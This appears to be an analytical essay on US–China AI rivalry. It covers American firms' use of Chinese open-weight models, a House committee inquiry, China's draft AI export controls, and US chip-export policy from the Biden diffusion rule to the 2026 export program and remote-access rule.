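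Luong also cites Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as estimating that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. Casado was talking only about startups that use open models, a minority of startups, so the share of all startups is much lower.

Chinese developers have business reasons for giving models away. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a startup short of chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model, and that an open release lets customers supply their own computing power. Releasing a model also attracts investors' and recruits' attention. A company could release open models for these reasons without wanting to make foreign users dependent.

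Yet some people in China do hope for that result. The chairmen quote researchers at a state academy who described combining low-cost technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Researchers don't set policy, but China's cabinet, the State Council, has also called for an open-source ecosystem with international influence. The chairmen have stronger evidence that these ambitions exist than that open weights can achieve them.

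### What three American companies told Congress

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had asked for documents and briefings from the food delivery company DoorDash, Airbnb, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees also received classified briefings and spoke to federal agencies, academics, security executives and American AI developers, some of whom compete with the Chinese models.

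The three companies are case studies, which the chairmen describe as "illustrative, not exhaustive." At least one was already known to use a Chinese model when the committees wrote to it. According to Global Times, their letter to DoorDash cited a post in which the company's founder described giving lower-level work to a Chinese model. The cases therefore help explain how companies use these models, but they cannot be used to estimate how many do.

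The chairmen used downloads to measure overall use. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading public library over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026). That is more than twice the share Meinhardt and colleagues found for the year to August 2025, although the two counts may differ in method. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because one company's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times while another company runs its whole business on a single download.

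Airbnb uses one customised version of Qwen to power an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, IANS reported. Many travellers would notice if Qwen suddenly became unavailable, but the volume of traffic does not show how hard the model would be to replace. Airbnb could switch to another model once it had adapted and tested one, which might take a week or a year.

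DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months. It said it could switch most of its other uses to other models almost immediately.

The chairmen present the 25 families as a sign of how deeply Chinese technology has spread, but the number could equally be a sign that DoorDash changes models easily, since a company locked into one supplier would not be running so many. The $5,000 threshold is also low for a company of DoorDash's size. The six-month estimate is more worrying, but replacing an American model built into the same system would presumably take about as long. The estimate also comes from a company under investigation, which had good reason to tell Congress that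 it could leave.

Anysphere's case is different because the people who depended on a Chinese model didn't know it. The company built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base from Moonshot, which became public only after an independent developer identified it. A bank with a rule against Chinese models could have unknowingly broken it by buying Anysphere's Cursor. The chairmen argue, correctly, that tracing models through other products is far harder than finding a radio on a tower. Their proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would help identify any hidden supplier, including American ones.

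The comparison with Huawei is less convincing on removal. A Chinese model may be harder to find than a Chinese base station, but replacing the model requires no work on towers and, by DoorDash's account, takes months at worst.

In announcing the findings in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the two chairmen described the Chinese products as "cheap, capable". They found that companies chose the models for being inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems, and said American developers offered nothing that matched this combination. In the independent ranking the chairmen consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. DoorDash's claim that it could drop most of the Chinese models at once is hard to reconcile with the headline's talk of addiction.

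Chinese experts objected to the inquiry as political. One of them, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, told Global Times that American politicians were using national security to protect the high prices of leading American AI firms. The chairmen do want to help American developers, and the first group of their recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Their interest in the outcome doesn't make their evidence wrong, and much of the evidence that weakens their case comes from their own investigation.

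### What Beijing could withhold

Li's other point was that companies can download open-weight models and host them themselves, which is the main difficulty for the dependence argument. A developer cannot recall a downloaded copy or raise the contract price for a company that has no contract. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. China's armed forces seem to value the same independence. According to IANS, the committees found that one military project called for four developers' models on an isolated network.

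The chairmen reply that the terms are changing. A copy of a model soon falls behind if it is not updated. New licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which partly reverses the looser terms introduced in 2025. The chairmen add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The point about licences is true but limited. New terms apply only to new versions, so users can keep an old version under its original terms. Meta, an American company, has also required the largest commercial users of its Llama models to seek a separate licence since 2023. Not every Chinese developer has tightened its terms. DeepSeek, for example, released V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence in 2026.

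A single developer would also gain little by holding back its next model, because its customers could switch to a Chinese rival. Beijing would have to make every Chinese developer hold back new models at once to gain real leverage. Users would then have to choose between the best open model from another country and a closed American one. They would pay more or get somewhat weaker results, but their existing systems would keep running. How much they would lose depends on how far American and European open models lag behind Chinese ones, the gap the chairmen complain about.

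Chinese officials discussed such restrictions throughout the summer of 2026. Officials led by the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Webster wrote in August that the government could stop open releases but had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

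Two weeks later, China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. They invited comments until 15 November and required companies to register exports of the listed technologies in the meantime. The draft would exempt any technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

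A model is restricted if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable, according to Rong Zhihui's Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are large enough to qualify, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro is in the top ten, but their open versions are exempt because the developers have already released them. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also large enough, and it is not exempt because Baidu kept it closed.

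Rong links the new rules to Manus, a startup that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The registration rules fit this explanation, since they cover transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of control. They seem aimed more at foreign buyers of Chinese companies than at foreign users of Chinese models.

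Access to future releases is less secure than access to past ones. The ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that a company wanting to open-source a listed technology would automatically get a licence almost as soon as it applied (Xie and Huang, 谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). But the company would still need the licence, and the ministry can stop granting it. If Webster is right that Beijing could already block a release by other means, the draft gives it a more orderly procedure but little new power.

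The October draft does not apply to DoorDash's 25 model families, and it supports the chairmen's more modest claim that nobody should count on the next one. It also exempts access through apps, websites and developers' own servers. Customers who rely on that access are the ones a supplier can cut off at any moment, so the exemption protects Chinese sales without making foreign users less dependent.

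One provision does tie access to diplomacy. Xie and Huang report that members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi announced in July, would get easier terms for technology they need for joint projects and training. Governments would have to consider what they might lose by not joining.

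## Two remedies: rationing American AI and promoting its export

A government that accepted every American warning about Chinese technology would still need another source of AI. The Biden administration promised partners help, then limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The second Trump administration dropped those limits and began promoting American AI exports, but it restricted some chip sales again in November 2026.

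### Digital solidarity

In May 2024 the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* offered other countries "digital solidarity", meaning a willingness to work together on shared goals, help partners build capacity and support one another, such as after a cyberattack. The department promised to work at every layer of the technology stack, from undersea cables to cloud services and AI, with particular attention to emerging economies.

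The State Department still described China as the most persistent cyber threat to American networks. But under digital solidarity it promised governments more suppliers to choose from, instead of mainly telling them which to exclude, as it had under the Clean Network. It tied resilience to "a diversity of products and services made by trusted technology vendors". Eight months later, the Commerce Department, which was responsible for chip exports, rationed them.

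### The AI diffusion rule

The rule BIS issued in January 2025 covered advanced AI chips, most of them Nvidia's, and the weights of the most capable closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No limit |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Yemen | A national allowance, with extra routes for small orders and approved operators |
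| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the top tier excluded Poland and the Baltic states, allies that strongly supported American security policy. CSIS inferred that Washington wanted allies that could also enforce export controls as strictly as it did.

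BIS set the middle tier's allowance in "total processing performance", or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The rule's text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave each middle-tier country 790,000,000 TPP, so the conversion is:

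- One H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830 TPP
- National allowance: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 H100s

CSIS put the cost of that many chips at roughly $1.25 billion. The allowance covered 2025 to 2027, and BIS would refuse further licences once a country had used it up. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

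Because the allowance was an amount of computing power, it would cover fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS calculated that it came to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The allowance would stay the same while developers elsewhere used more computing power every year. CSIS concluded that the rule was meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI.

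Buyers had two main ways to get chips without using up the national allowance, as BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said would cover the overwhelming majority of orders. Larger buyers could apply for approval as trusted operators. Once approved, a company based in the United States or a top-tier country could put up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company based in the middle tier could install the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027, more than six times the national allowance.

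The limit therefore most affected local companies that wanted large data centres but could not get approval. The diffusion rule required all applicants to meet strict security standards, and those from the middle tier also had to show that they were cutting out Chinese suppliers. The rule would have rewarded companies with chips for giving up Chinese equipment, as the Clean Network had asked them to do.

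The White House said it wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It expected foreign customers to use approved operators, many of them American, who would protect the chips from smugglers and the most advanced models from theft. Other governments would have a reason to adopt American security rules, and their hospitals and universities could still buy what they needed. The plan depended on customers preferring a limited supply of American chips to the alternatives.

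### Would rationing push buyers to Huawei?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that countries in the middle tier would doubt whether they could get enough American technology and would turn to China. Microsoft sells cloud services in many of those countries, so it had a commercial interest in the argument. But a government planning a ten-year data centre project could reasonably worry about a supplier that had published allowances covering only three years.

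CSIS doubted that Huawei could replace Nvidia in the short term, because Huawei was one or two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing. CSIS was more concerned about a gradual loss of American influence. Middle-tier countries might build a less advanced stack of their own to gain some independence from Washington as well as Beijing. Because the rule controlled the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, it might also push these countries towards open models, where China already led.

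Malaysia shows why both sides were worried. CSIS cited projections that the country's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. The American company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have exceeded the 7% limit. Yet ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of the new capacity. A limit strict enough to keep computing power from ByteDance would also hurt Oracle and its Malaysian customers.

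The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, so nobody found out which prediction was right.

### The rescission and the Huawei guidance

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) mainly argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had reported a few days earlier that the administration wanted a simpler system.

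BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips the same day. BIS said that using the chips anywhere in the world "violates" US export controls, according to *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), a note by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. BIS soon revised its press release, as the law firm Akin noted on 16 May in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The new version said only that the guidance alerted industry to the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including some Ascend models.

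The change affected tone more than law. Crowell & Moring's longer analysis, *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), explains that BIS presumed a violation for three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, reasoning that their makers had probably used American technology or machinery without the required US licence. Anyone who then used, sold, financed or repaired the chips could be continuing the violation, even a foreign company with no other American connection. A company could try to rebut the presumption, but the lawyers expected that to be difficult.

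China's Commerce Ministry objected and warned that anyone who helped enforce the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A bank with branches in both countries could therefore face legal trouble whether it rented Ascend chips or refused to. The guidance also shows that the administration was making the main alternative to American chips legally dangerous instead of relying on exports alone.

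### The American AI Exports Program

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for selling the full American AI stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan described failing to meet foreign demand as an "unforced error", because those countries would turn to America's rivals. The Biden administration had treated the uncontrolled spread of chips as the greater danger. The Action Plan reversed those priorities by putting more emphasis on lost sales, although it also called for tighter enforcement against smuggling.

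On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an executive order to carry out the export policy. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) gave the aims as strengthening relations with allies and securing "our continued technological dominance". The order required the Commerce Department to set up a programme for full-stack export packages, which combine American chips, cloud, models, security and applications. When the department asked for advice that October, it received 238 comments, according to the Federal Register (2025).

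A consortium of companies proposes a package, names the countries it hopes to sell to, and says who would build, own and run the data centres. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. Successful packages go on what officials call a "menu", which American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. The sellers get faster export control reviews and priority for federal financing, which can include loans, guarantees and insurance against political risk.

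The package offered by the software company Salesforce shows what a buyer would get. As described by Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, it runs on Salesforce's cloud architecture on American infrastructure, and a product called Informatica manages the data. Another Salesforce product runs AI agents for the customer, using the company's own models and other developers'. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a later executive order told agencies to use in place of "AI".)

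David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said in July 2026 that the department had received 78 applications to the export program, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff to do the work. On 16 November the department named the first 33 packages. Two weeks later it was due to open a second phase, in which companies can seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

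These numbers measure interest among sellers. They don't show how many offers on the menu led to sales, or whether the buyers would otherwise have bought from China. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) made a related criticism, urging the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

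The largest deals may not need much help from the programme. In November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement with Qatar that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. Qatar can afford its own data centres, so American chipmakers would want its business anyway, but it needed Washington's permission to buy the chips. A better test of the programme would be a poorer country that had been about to accept a Chinese loan and a Huawei network.

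### The November 2026 chip rule

On the day the Commerce Department named the 33 packages, it released a rule restricting chip sales to some foreign data centres. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It also formally removed the diffusion rule, 18 months after the announcement that BIS would not enforce it.

Its first target is Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. The United States already restricted sales of the chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese developer could train a model on chips in Malaysia without owning them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)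 gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts because it did not consider them as serious a security threat.

BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of smuggling from these countries higher than usual. In one already prominent case, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported.

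Companies with American headquarters do not need the new licence for the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. Oracle can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, much as it could have as a trusted operator under the Biden rule. The new rule covers fewer countries and sets no national allowance, but Malaysian officials could reasonably be confused by the claim that the United States has stopped treating partners as second-tier.

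### Could China fill the gap?

Both administrations saw China as the likely alternative for countries that could not get enough American AI, but they disagreed about how soon China could supply those countries. The evidence suggests that China could not export chips on a large scale in 2025 and still cannot.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. Even if Huawei had exported all of them and each had matched an H100, they would have filled the allowances of only four middle-tier countries under Biden's diffusion rule. Kessler added that China was catching up quickly and that Americans should not feel too secure, but his estimate undercuts the claim that the rule would soon have driven Nvidia's foreign customers to Huawei.

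In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister said that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips for a national AI project. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, but by then David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, had cited it as proof that the full Chinese stack had arrived. The 3,000 chips would have been about 6% of the number of H100s that the Biden rule allowed Malaysia.

More recent comparisons also favour the United States. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI found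 that China had plenty of energy but that Huawei made far fewer chips than Nvidia. A comparison of two sites doesn't measure either country's total capacity, but China would struggle to build data centres the size of Colossus 2 abroad while it is short of chips at home.

The chip shortage matters less for the networks and open-weight models that Chinese firms already supply. A customer might need only a few hundred chips to run a Chinese model for its own staff, and those chips could be American. Selling a country more Nvidia chips doesn't stop it from using a Chinese model such as Qwen, and may make Qwen easier to run. The Action Plan's warning about lost customers is therefore more convincing for models and networks than for the chips that the diffusion rule rationed.

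### Dependence on the American stack

If bundled technology is hard to leave, a full-stack American package should be hard to leave too. Researchers at Chatham House have criticised the American offer for treating other countries as "customers, not partners". A customer can choose a package but has little say over the terms on which Washington later allows upgrades. The White House gave American dominance as the programme's purpose, which does not help answer the criticism.

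In June 2026, US export controls briefly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable model for general use. Foreign companies that had connected their systems to Fable 5 had no copy to run themselves, whereas a company running a downloaded Qwen model could have kept working. The episode gave critics of the United States a clear example of the risk of depending on American AI. The House chairmen who warned about Chinese models, by contrast, could cite only reports that Beijing had considered restricting access to future models.

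The short interruption shows that a supplier's government can stop the service even when the customer has done nothing wrong, though it does not show that Washington was trying to extract a concession. The same fear arose in 2025, when the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court, but European politicians still cite the case when they argue for local suppliers.

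The administration replies that no country can make everything itself. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued in New Delhi in February 2026 that real sovereignty means owning the best technology and using it for national ends, and that countries that wait until they are self-sufficient will fall behind. He said American companies could build data centres for buyers to own, and he announced plans to include partner countries' AI companies in the export packages. On export controls, BIS (2026) presents the November rule as preventing misuse of sensitive technology while promoting its "legitimate commercial" use around the world.

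Kratsios is right that self-sufficiency is unrealistic for nearly every country, and including local companies would partly answer Chatham House. Owning the building and the chips also protects a buyer from some threats, since nobody can easily repossess them. But ownership would not have restored access to Fable 5, and a country that owns its chips still needs American permission for the next generation. The Action Plan offers a better answer for models by encouraging American developers to release open weights. A package built on an American open-weight model would leave the buyer with a copy that neither the developer nor Washington could switch off.
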